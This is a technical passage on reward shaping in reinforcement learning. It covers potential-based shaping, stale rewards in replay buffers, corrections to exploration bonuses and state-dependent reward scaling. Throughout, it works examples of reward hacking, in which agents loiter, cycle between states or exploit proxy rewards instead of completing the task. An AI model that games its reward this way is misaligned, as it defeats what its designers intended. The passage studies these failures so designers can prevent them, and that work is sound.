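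Some designers prefer to recommend actions rather than rate states, so they use a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on both. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions, because the potential shifts their values by different amounts. Suppose the potential in the corridor is 0.5 for moving right and 0 for the other actions. If the agent walks to the goal afterwards, the shaped values in cell 2 are 0.49 for moving right and 0.98 for first standing still. Without the correction, the agent would stand still even though the potential recommends moving right. Behboudian and colleagues also found an error in an earlier proof that potentials learned during training leave the best policy unchanged.

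### From the best policy to all policies

A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still allow reward hacking. With the penalty of 5 for moving left, an agent that steps back once on its way to the goal gets a return of about −4, while an agent that never leaves cell 0 gets 0. Moving right all the way is still best, but an agent that switched from the first policy to the second during training would get a higher return and stop reaching the goal.

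Skalse and colleagues would therefore call this reward and the task reward a hackable pair. Whether two rewards are hackable depends on which policies the agent can choose from. A proxy cannot lead to hacking if it is *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning it ranks all of those policies in the same order, or *trivial*, meaning it gives them all the same return. But a trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxy also avoids hacking, such as one that leaves out some details of the true reward but never contradicts it.

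Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some useful proxy reward never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, as long as the policies do not all lead to the same behaviour. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the order of two cleaning plans, although it treats some unequal plans as equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse the order, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

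If the robot may act at random, even the better proxy is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has an expected return of 0.6 under both rewards. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, its proxy return falls to 0.5 while its true return rises to 1.5. This illustrates a general theorem that once random policies are allowed, only equivalent or trivial rewards are unhackable.

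The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of each run. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. If the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, its return is a fraction λ of the way from the worst to the best under each reward. For any other policy, one value of λ matches its return under the first reward, and one value matches its return under the second. If these values were 0.4 and 0.6, a mixture with λ = 0.5 would do better than the policy under the first reward and worse under the second. That would be hacking, so the two values must be equal. Both rewards therefore put all policies in the same order.

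Agents usually choose each action according to the current state, so they cannot toss a coin once and commit to the outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for these agents with a geometric argument. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain enough slightly different policies for the proof to work.

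Potential-based shaping satisfies this demanding standard. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π under the task reward, its return with shaping is

J′(π) = J(π) − average of Φ(s₀)

As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the whole order stays intact and the shaped reward is equivalent to the task reward. Few other changes have this property. According to a result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards order all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes:

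- potential-based shaping
- multiplication of the whole reward by a positive constant
- shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leave its average unchanged

A designer who wants a proxy that is both informative and unhackable in this strict sense has only these options. Multiplying the reward by a factor that varies with the state is not one of them, though in some tasks it has the same effect.

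### A flawed task reward stays flawed

The guarantee applies only to the best policy under the task reward, so shaping doesn't correct a faulty task reward. Suppose a faulty sensor in the corridor adds 0.1 to the reward for every step that ends in cell 2, and the designer treats this as part of the task reward. An agent in cell 2 then gets a return of 10 if it stands there forever and 0.99 if it finishes. Potential-based shaping changes these returns to 9.5 and 0.49, so standing still is still better. Likewise, if driving in circles is the best way to score points in the boat race, it remains the best policy after shaping with any potential, including one that measures distance along the track.

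Reward hacking can also occur when the task reward has no fault in the ordinary sense. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything else people care about, and that their theorem also applies to the relationship between the two. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching the end of a corridor loses no reward by knocking over a vase on the way. Skalse and colleagues advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before putting it to use.

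## What breaks the guarantee in practical training?

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the potential is fixed, but many training programs revise the potential as the agent learns. The guarantee can still hold if the program combines old and new values correctly, which is easy to get wrong when the agent learns from stored experience. Rewards that don't come from a potential, such as exploration bonuses, need a separate correction. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the best possible policy, which the agent may be far from when training stops.

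### Potentials that change during training

In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials. If Φₖ is the potential when the agent leaves state s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The sum still telescopes, because the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. Suppose the potential of cell 3 in the corridor drops from 0.75 to 0.6 just as the agent steps there from cell 2. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094 for this step and −0.6 for the next step, into the goal. The discounted total is −0.5, which is minus the potential of cell 2, just as with a fixed potential.

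If the program instead used only the old potential for the first step and only the new one for the second, the total would be about −0.35. The agent would gain 0.15 by passing through cell 3 at the right moment, and because this gain depends on the route, it can change which policy is best.

According to Bahrpeyma, the theorem also requires that the potential stay within fixed bounds, that its value at the end of an episode not depend on the agent's actions, and that each new value be available by the time the agent reaches the next state. A potential that changes on a preset schedule can easily meet these conditions. One that depends on the agent's value estimates is harder to justify. The theorem then applies to a larger problem, whose states include what the agent has learned so far, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result also holds for the original task. Errors in the value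 estimates also affect the rewards from which the agent learns those estimates.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Many agents learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that the training program samples at random. Each entry records a state, an action, the next state and a reward. When the potential changes, the stored shaping rewards become out of date. The program can keep them as they are, recompute one of the two potentials in each, or recompute both.

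Suppose an untrained model at first gives every cell of the corridor except the goal a potential of 0.1, and later learns the correct values of P. The stored steps then have these rewards, including the task reward:

| Stored step | As recorded | Only the next cell refreshed | Both cells refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to 3 | −0.001 | 0.6425 | 0.2425 |
| Cell 3 back to 2 | −0.001 | 0.395 | −0.255 |
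| Staying in cell 3 | −0.001 | 0.6425 | −0.0075 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

Refreshing only the next cell's number gives the agent a reason to loiter again. An agent that learns from these samples would value standing in cell 3 forever at about 64 (0.6425 / (1 − 0.99)) and finishing at 0.9. The number added on arrival no longer matches the number subtracted on departure, so neither theorem applies.

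If the program updates every stored reward to match the current potential, the theorem for fixed potentials applies until the next revision. Each revision leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the action values, so a neural network that has learned the old values has to adjust.

Leaving the rewards as recorded keeps their sum correct along the original run, but a random sample mixes steps from different runs. In an extreme case, the buffer might contain forward steps from late in training, with a reward of 0.2425, and backward steps from early on, with a penalty of only 0.001. Going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 would then have an estimated value of about 12, until new backward steps entered the buffer with their proper penalty of 0.255.

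Bahrpeyma suggests either keeping the potential fixed for long stretches and emptying the buffer between them, which wastes data, or limiting how fast the potential can change. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best. Agents that learn only from fresh experience avoid stale rewards but still have to keep up with a changing potential.

### A potential learned from a vision-language model

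Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms with a potential that changes in this way. Their program repeatedly shows a vision-language model two images from the robot's experience, with a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to it. A second network learns a score g(s) that predicts these choices. The potential is

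Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−g(s)))

and zero in terminal states. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal and ending the episode there still pays a positive amount. Whenever the second network has trained on new answers, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

The researchers used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the models often gave wrong answers. On image pairs from seven tasks, accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. One of the two models chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the order of the images.

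The potential still sped up learning compared with the task reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. On a button-pressing task, where accuracy was 59.4%, the agent learned faster than with a reward people had designed for the purpose. Müller and Kudenko also tested an existing method that adds the learned score directly to the task reward, without turning it into a potential. This method did about as well as the potential on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, so the potential form seems to have protected the agent from some of the model's mistakes.

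In another test, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. The agent tended to learn more slowly at first, but it still learned the task and eventually outperformed an agent without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping may have made exploration more efficient even when it pointed away from the goal. An improvement over no shaping is therefore weak evidence that the model's judgements were useful. Learning also sped up as the answers became more accurate, with clear gains from 60% accuracy, which is better evidence that the judgements helped.

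Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem to argue that revising the potential leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma doubts that this follows, because Müller and Kudenko's description leaves unclear whether the program updates one or both of the potentials in each stored reward. The most natural reading is that it updates both. In that case the agent has no false incentive of the kind in the table, but the theorem for fixed potentials applies, one revision at a time, rather than the 2012 theorem.

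### Turning advice into a potential

A mistake about changing potentials went unnoticed for several years. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential. Suppose an adviser gives a number A(s, a) for each action, such as 1 for a good move and 0 for a bad one. The method looks for a potential whose discounted change equals the advice:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

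Here a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), which is the equation for the value of an action when the reward is −A. The agent can therefore learn Φ from experience the same way it learns ordinary values.

An agent with a potential that depends on actions must add the potential back before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it only needs to add back the potential from the start of training. They set this to zero, which left nothing to add. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later showed that the agent has to add back the current potential, because at time t its values are

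Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

Once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals the advice, so an agent that leaves out the correction adds raw advice to its task reward. In the corridor, advice that gives a reward of 0.25 for every move to the right would bring back the loop between cells 2 and 3.

The original experiments used only good advice, which hid the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice in a four-cell grid, where the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method did not settle on the best policy, even with more exploration. The corrected method did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative during training. The agent then adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions the adviser recommends.

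Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent follows only what it has learned about the task. With good advice, PIES learned faster than an agent without advice, both in a grid of 400 cells and when balancing a pole on a cart. With bad advice, it still found the best policy in the small grid. But the researchers chose the best-performing C for each case, which in the small grid was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune C in advance this way.

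### Correcting bonuses for exploration

Bonuses for exploration, such as the payment for new screens in *Pokémon Red*, usually depend on everything the agent has seen, so a potential over states cannot produce them. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, correct for this with a method called PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual, and on the last of N steps the program takes them all back:

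last extra reward = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

The divisions offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 on the first of ten steps leads to a deduction of about 0.547 on the last, which equals 0.5 when discounted back to the first step.

At any point in an episode, future bonuses and their deductions cancel out, leaving only the deduction for bonuses the agent has already received, which it can no longer change. This argument requires that every episode ends and that no bonus depends on later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet the second condition, but "empowerment" does not, because it rewards states according to how strongly the agent's future actions can influence what happens.

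Forbes and colleagues tested a version of PBIM that also subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. They used a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a fairly large bonus, agents with this version learned to finish in about 52 steps on average, compared with 60 for agents with the uncorrected bonus, and they needed 1.67 million training steps instead of 2.88 million. Agents without a bonus never learned the task at that setting. With a smaller bonus and a lower discount factor, agents with the uncorrected bonus learned fastest, and agents without a bonus ended up with the shortest routes.

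Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalise the idea. Their method, *Generalized Reward Matching*, lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ · m(t, i) · Fᵢ, summed over i from 0 to t

The number m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the program deducts at step t. For each bonus, these shares must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program may not deduct a bonus before the agent has received it. As before, the bonuses must not depend on later actions. PBIM is the case where the program deducts everything at the end. If the program instead deducts each bonus as soon as the agent receives it, no bonus is left. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policy can be written in this form, and some versions did better than PBIM in their small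 test environments.

A third method, ADOPS, lets the agent keep part of its bonuses. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, point out that bonuses need not cancel out, provided that the best actions stay equally good and all others stay worse. Write V(s) and Q(s, a) for expected task returns, and V_I for the expected return from bonuses. An action that is worse for the task stays worse if its bonus satisfies

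F′ < [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + [V_I(s) − γV_I(s′)]

The first bracket is how much task return the action loses, and the second is how much return it loses from later bonuses. If a bonus exceeds this limit, ADOPS lowers it to just below the limit. If an action is at least as good for the task as the agent's current policy, ADOPS raises its bonus if necessary so that the action does not look worse.

In cell 3 of the corridor, moving right is worth 1, and waiting one step before finishing is worth 0.99. If waiting earned a bonus of 0.3 and there were no other bonuses, ADOPS would cut it to just under 0.01, while PBIM would give the full 0.3 and deduct it later. ADOPS works even if episodes never end or bonuses depend on later actions, but it needs good estimates of V, Q and V_I. The proof also assumes that training does not settle on a policy that changing the action in a single state would clearly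 improve.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared all these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an exploration bonus to score at all. The bonus was high when the agent saw something unfamiliar, as measured by a neural network's prediction errors. The table compares each method's final score with that of agents trained on the uncorrected bonus. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

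| Method | Final score against the uncorrected bonus | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | never scored a point | 1 per version |
| Generalized Reward Matching, one-step delay | lower (p = 0.031) | 10 |
| The same, with the average bonus subtracted | lower (p = 0.009) | 10 |
| PIES | lower (p = 0.059) | 20 |
| ADOPS | higher on average | 20 |
| ADOPS with a correction that grows during training | higher (p = 0.038) | 20 |

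PBIM failed because episodes of this game can be very long. At γ = 0.99, a bonus received 1,000 steps before the end leads to a deduction about 23,000 times as large. The discounted sums are still correct, but a network can't learn well from such large numbers. Generalized Reward Matching worked better the sooner it deducted the bonuses, so the researchers used a delay of one step. Agents with PIES did well at first, then got much worse as the bonus faded to zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

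The best method combined ADOPS with a gradual start. Early estimates of V and Q are poor, so the agent first received the plain bonus, and the correction grew to full strength by the end. The evidence that this method beats the plain bonus is modest, because the p-value of 0.038 comes from one of many comparisons in a single game and the researchers were testing their own method. All the ADOPS versions beat PIES much more clearly, with p-values below 0.0001.

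### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state has no effect on which policy is best. It can nevertheless decide whether an agent learns anything, as Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found. They write the shifted potential as

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1)

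which adds b to the reward on every step except the last. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, the potential of each state drops by 100.

The constant b matters because of the agent's initial values. If every entry in its table starts at Q₀, trying an action for the first time raises that action's entry only if the reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Suppose the entries start at 0 and each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1. The correct step from cell 1 to cell 2 then gives −1 + 0.245, so its entry falls and the agent next tries something else. With b = 1, the same step gives 0.245 while standing still gives slightly less than zero, so the agent can tell them apart at once. In general, b should be (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the usual reward per step.

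In a grid where the only reward was at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 training steps only when b matched the starting values. Their potential was based on the exact distance to the goal, so it contained all the guidance they needed. In a similar grid, using the true state values as the potential, which is ideal in theory, did not help agents whose entries started at 1 or −1.

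The effect also appeared in neural networks, whose starting values a designer can't easily set. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and each step gives a reward of −1, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best results. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, every positive b tested kept performance close to zero.

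The last step is a likely reason for the failure in Cart Pole. The potential must be zero when an episode ends, so with b = 1 and γ = 0.99, letting the pole fall adds 100 to the reward at once. Keeping it up adds 1 per step and 100 at the end, which comes to the same discounted total, but until the agent learns this, letting the pole fall looks far better. Similarly, in the grid with a penalty for each step, some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, because that ending had given them a large reward.

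Shaping can also penalize progress when the progress estimates are fine-grained. If a robot is at Φ = 0.75 and each step raises this by 0.005, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.755 − 0.75, or about −0.003. At this level, only gains above about 0.0076 earn a positive reward. If the potential is made negative, small losses of progress earn a reward instead. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially with progress, so that the smallest rewarded gain is the same at every level. With their base of 32, that gain would be about 0.003.

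### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

The theorems compare finished policies and don't show which policy an agent will have after a million steps of training. For example, PBIM without the average subtracted has the same guarantee as the version that did well in the task with the key and the door, but at the larger bonus settings its agents never learned to reach the goal. They received positive bonuses throughout an episode and a large deduction at the end, so at first they learned that places near the end of an episode, including the goal, were bad. Unlimited training would correct this mistake, but the experiment ended before that happened.

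The guarantee describes agents that have finished learning, but designers use shaping to help agents that are still learning. Forbes and colleagues rely on this difference. PBIM deducts the bonuses late, so the agent has trouble learning that they are worth nothing overall, and it explores more while it pursues them. If training stops too early, the agent may still be pursuing bonuses instead of the task.

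Bahrpeyma therefore recommends measuring the task reward separately throughout training and testing the agent with deliberately misleading guidance. To see whether revising a potential is worth the effort, a designer should also compare the agent with one trained without shaping, one trained with the best available fixed potential, and one trained with the same method but without the revisions.

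## What happens when a reward is multiplied by a factor that depends on the state?

Multiplying the task reward by a factor that varies with the state can change which policy is best, even if the factor is always positive. A designer can undo this effect exactly by adjusting the discount factor at the same time. Multiplying a progress bonus by such a factor can also make it possible again for the agent to gain reward by cycling through the same states. Some programs learn the scaling factor during training and evaluate it by the task reward.

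### Constant and varying factors

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that multiplying rewards by a positive constant also preserves every preference between gambles, for example between a 50% chance of each of two runs and the certainty of a third.

A constant factor can still affect an agent that chooses actions at random with probabilities based on their values. Under one common rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value. If two actions have values of 1 and 0.792, the agent picks the better one 55% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises this to 89%. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the agent explores less when the rewards are larger.

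A factor that varies between states can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent in state A can take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or move to state B with no reward and collect 0.8 there one step later. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so the agent should take the 1. If rewards are multiplied by a factor w, with w(A) = 1 and w(B) = 1.5, waiting is worth 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188, so the agent should wait. With w(A) still at 1, any w(B) above about 1.26 has this effect.

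The exact condition from Skalse and colleagues confirms this. Taking the reward of 1 was the best action in A, so Ψ(A), the value of A under the new reward, would have to equal 1. But Ψ(B) is 1.2, so Ψ(A) would also have to be at least 1.188, and no function can meet both requirements.

In the corridor, the same kind of factor, w(s) = 1 + P(s), does no harm. The only reward is the 1.75 for stepping from cell 3 to the goal, and every successful run ends with that step, so the factor acts like a constant. Problems arise when rewards come from several states with different factors, as in A and B.

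A factor that grows near the goal also enlarges the penalties there. Suppose every step in the corridor carries a penalty of 0.01 unless it reaches the goal. Without the factor, an agent that hasn't found the goal yet expects a total discounted penalty of 1 wherever it stands. With the factor, the total is 1.75 if it stays in cell 3 forever, but only about 1.01 if it walks back to cell 0 and stays there. Reaching the goal is still the best policy, but until the agent finds the goal, it learns to move away from it.

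Larger penalties can change the best policy too. A robot might get a reward of 0.5 for picking up a cup, then take a penalty of 0.4 for the effort of putting it on a shelf. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole job is worth 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.104, so the robot should do it. A factor of 1.5 on the second step raises the penalty to 0.6. The job is then worth 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.6 = −0.094, and the robot does better to leave the cup alone.

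### Changing the discount to match

The value of an action is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γV(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. Multiplying both sides by w(s) gives

w(s)Q(s, a) = average of [w(s)r + γw(s)V(s′)]

The last term contains V(s′), but we need the scaled value w(s′)V(s′). Multiplying and dividing by w(s′) produces it:

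w(s)Q(s, a) = average of [w(s)r + (γw(s)/w(s′)) · w(s′)V(s′)]

This is the usual equation for the value of an action, with w(s)r as the reward and a new discount factor for each step:

γ′(s, s′) = γw(s)/w(s′)

The new values are therefore Q′(s, a) = w(s)Q(s, a). All actions in a state have their values multiplied by the same positive number, so their ranking stays the same. In the example, the discount for moving from A to B becomes 0.99 × 1/1.5 = 0.66:

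| Reward | Discount from A to B | Take the reward in A | Wait for the reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 1 | 0.792 |
| Scaled | 0.99 | 1 | 1.188 |
| Scaled, with the new discount | 0.66 | 1 | 0.792 |

The repair works because terms cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping. When the agent multiplies the discounts together, the factor w for each state in between appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so after t steps the product is γᵗw(s₀)/w(sₜ). The reward at that point is w(sₜ) times the original reward, so w(sₜ) cancels too. The agent's return on any run is therefore w(s₀) times its original return.

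If all runs start in the same state, the factor doesn't change the ranking of policies. If they start in different states, the factor gives some starts more weight than others. The best action in each state stays the same, but two suboptimal policies may swap places when ranked by average return.

Several conditions apply:

- The factor must be positive. A factor of zero erases rewards, and a negative one turns them into penalties.
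- It must multiply the whole reward, including any penalties and bonuses.
- If there are infinitely many states, it should stay between two fixed positive bounds.
- It must depend only on the state that the agent is leaving.

The last condition is easy to miss. Suppose an agent can choose between two exits with rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the program multiplies these rewards by 1 and 1.5 respectively. The rewards become 1 and 1.2, so the second exit is now the better choice. No discount can correct this, because no rewards follow the exit. A factor that depends on the action causes the same problem. If the factor depends on the agent's history, such as the guidewire agent's best distance so far, the designer has to include that history in the state.

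### Discounts above 1

The new discount can exceed 1. With w(s) = 1 + P(s) in the corridor, it is 0.99 × 1.5/1.75, or about 0.85, for the step from cell 2 to cell 3, and 0.99 × 1.75/1.5, or about 1.16, for the step back. Rewards could add up to infinity if the discount stayed above 1, but these two discounts multiply to 0.99², the original discount for two steps. The discounts around any loop likewise multiply to the original discount for the same number of steps.

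Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, give the general condition for problems with finitely many states. An optimal policy exists, and the standard methods find it, if the long-run geometric average of the discount is below 1 under every policy. The discount may depend on the state, the action and the next state, and it may sometimes exceed 1. Economists need this result because real interest rates are sometimes negative, which makes money next year worth more than money today. In one model Sargent and Stachurski check, the discount factor ranges from 0.95 to 1.04, but its long-run average is 0.9996. In the repaired corridor, the long-run average is always 0.99 because the factors cancel.

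Sargent and Stachurski also describe when two decision problems are the same problem in different units. It must be possible to translate the values of one problem into those of the other without changing their order, and the rule for evaluating each policy must translate in the same way. Multiplying every state's value by w(s) is such a translation.

Most training programs accept only one discount factor, so a designer who wants to use the repair may have to rewrite part of the algorithm. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) describes problems in which the discount can differ for each transition, and shows how to convert them into problems where it depends only on the state, though this adds states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to replace state-dependent discounts with a single one, γ_max, the highest of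 them. In a state with a lower discount, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max. To make up for the lost steps, the program multiplies the reward by γ_max/γ(s) whenever the episode continues.

In the example, the agent would leave A with a discount of 0.99, but one time in three the episode would end without a reward. Waiting would then be worth 0.99 × 2/3 × 1.2 = 0.792, as it should be. The reward of 1 would become 1.5 with probability 2/3, which still averages 1. This conversion applies only when all discounts are below 1, so it doesn't cover the step back from cell 3 to cell 2.

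A designer can also change the discount factor and adjust the reward to compensate. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that for any reward and any two discount factors between 0 and 1, some new reward has the same optimal policies and optimal values under the second factor as the original had under the first. One such reward is each state's optimal value minus the second factor times the highest optimal value among the states that can follow. This construction is of little help in training, because a designer who knew those values would already know what the agent should do.

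Like potential-based shaping, the repair preserves the original task, so it removes any extra incentive to reach states with a high factor. It changes only the size of the numbers during learning. In cell 3 of the corridor, moving right is 0.01 better than standing still, and a factor of 1.75 increases the difference to 0.0175. If a neural network's errors stay the same size, it will misrank the two actions less often. A designer who wants to give some rewards more weight than they have in the original task should leave the discount unchanged and accept that the task has changed.

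### Multiplying a bonus for progress

Designers often multiply only the progress bonus, not the task reward. Without discounting, the unscaled increase in progress, P(s′) − P(s), adds up to zero over a loop because the gains and losses cancel. They no longer cancel if the factor differs between the step forward and the step back.

Suppose each change in P in the corridor is multiplied by 1 + P, using the P of the cell the agent enters. The step from cell 2 to cell 3 then earns 0.25 × 1.75 = 0.4375, and the step back earns −0.25 × 1.5 = −0.375. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever from cell 2 has a return of about 3.33, while finishing has a return of about 1.92, including the task reward of 1, so the agent should cycle. If the factor instead uses the P of the cell the agent leaves, the step forward earns 0.375 and the step back earns −0.4375, so each round trip loses reward. With a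 factor that shrinks towards the goal, the two results would be reversed.

The safe way to give some parts of the task more weight is to put the factor inside the potential. The designer sets Φ(s) = w(s)P(s), where w(s) is the weight and P(s) measures progress, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged, and this guarantee holds for any fixed w, as long as Φ is zero wherever an episode ends.

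A more elaborate scaling appears in *Robo-Dopamine*, which trains a model to compare two moments in a robot's work. Its training labels divide gains by the distance that remained and losses by the distance already covered:

gain: (P(s′) − P(s)) / (1 − P(s))

loss: (P(s′) − P(s)) / P(s)

A robot that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 has covered half of what remained, so the label is 0.5. If it goes back to 0.8, it loses a ninth of what it had achieved, for a label of about −0.11. Early in the task the pattern is the opposite:

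| Round trip | Forward | Back | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 and back | 0.50 | −0.11 | +0.39 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 and back | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 and back | 0.11 | −0.50 | −0.39 |

If a designer used these labels directly as rewards, any loop centred above the halfway point would earn a positive total reward, and any loop centred below it a negative one. With γ = 0.99 and a task reward of 1, cycling forever between 0.8 and 0.9 would return about 19.6, while finishing by way of 0.9 would return about 2.5. Near the start, a small gain followed by an equal setback would leave the agent worse off than doing nothing, which discourages trying.

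*Robo-Dopamine* converts the labels back into progress values and computes rewards from those values instead of using the labels directly. The conversion multiplies a predicted gain by the distance remaining and a predicted loss by the distance covered. Starting from a progress value of 0.8, a label of 0.5 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a label of −1/9 then gives 0.9 − 0.9/9 = 0.8, so the gain and loss cancel. The robot receives a potential-based reward computed from the converted values.

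The scaling limits the effect of model errors on the progress estimate. If the model predicted plain gains, its errors could add up over a long run and push the estimate above 1 or below 0. For example, a robot at 0.9 with a predicted gain of 0.15 would end up at 1.05. The scaled labels lie between −1 and 1, so even the largest predicted gain only takes the robot to 1.

### Learning how much weight to give a bonus

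A designer may not know where a bonus helps and where it misleads the agent. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a program find out. The agent trains on

r′ = r + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where f is the designer's bonus and z is a weight that a neural network computes for each state and action. The weight can be negative, so it can turn a bonus into a penalty.

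Training has two levels. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy on r′ with the current weights. At the upper level, the program measures how much task reward r the resulting policy earns and changes the weights to increase it. The two steps then repeat. This is called *bi-level optimisation* because the upper-level problem depends on the solution to the lower-level one.

The difficult part is working out how a small change in the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. *Explicit mapping* feeds the weights into the policy network as an extra input, so the program can calculate their effect on the agent's choices directly. *Meta-gradient learning* traces their effect through the latest update of the policy. The third, an incremental version of meta-gradient learning, also keeps track of earlier updates.

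In their main test, a cart had to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful bonus added 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightened the pole. With this bonus, the average weights in one version of the task rose from 1 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with incremental meta-gradient learning.

The researchers then made the bonus harmful by penalizing the agent 0.1 whenever the pole became straighter. An agent that added this penalty to its reward performed poorly throughout training, as did one that used the faulty 2015 method for turning advice into a potential. Agents that learned weights kept the pole up for about 130 steps using explicit mapping and about 180 using either meta-gradient method. Their weights had become negative, which turned the penalty into a reward for straightening the pole.

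The penalty in this test was harmful but informative, because it marked exactly the right actions and only its sign was wrong. Random bonuses between −1 and 1 contain no such information. With random bonuses, the best result was about 170 steps when the agent could vary the force continuously, and 150 when it had a fixed set of pushes. The methods still did better than simply adding the bonuses to the reward, mainly because they could limit the harm the bonuses did.

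A single learned weight for the whole task worked better than any of the three methods when the bonus was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, because the program had only one number to learn. But when Hu and colleagues made the bonus helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left, weights that depended on the state gave the best results. A designer who is unsure only about the overall size or sign of a bonus can therefore start with a single weight.

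### Scaling the task reward as well

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, learn weights for both the task reward and the bonus. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

r′ = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r + φ₃(s) · f(s, a)

where φ₁ is a learned extra reward and φ₂ and φ₃ are learned factors. The program also learns the discount factor. These are the same quantities that the exact repair adjusts, but BARFI uses one discount for all steps, so it generally can't cancel the effect of φ₂. It relies on the upper level to reject factors that lead to a poor return under the original reward.

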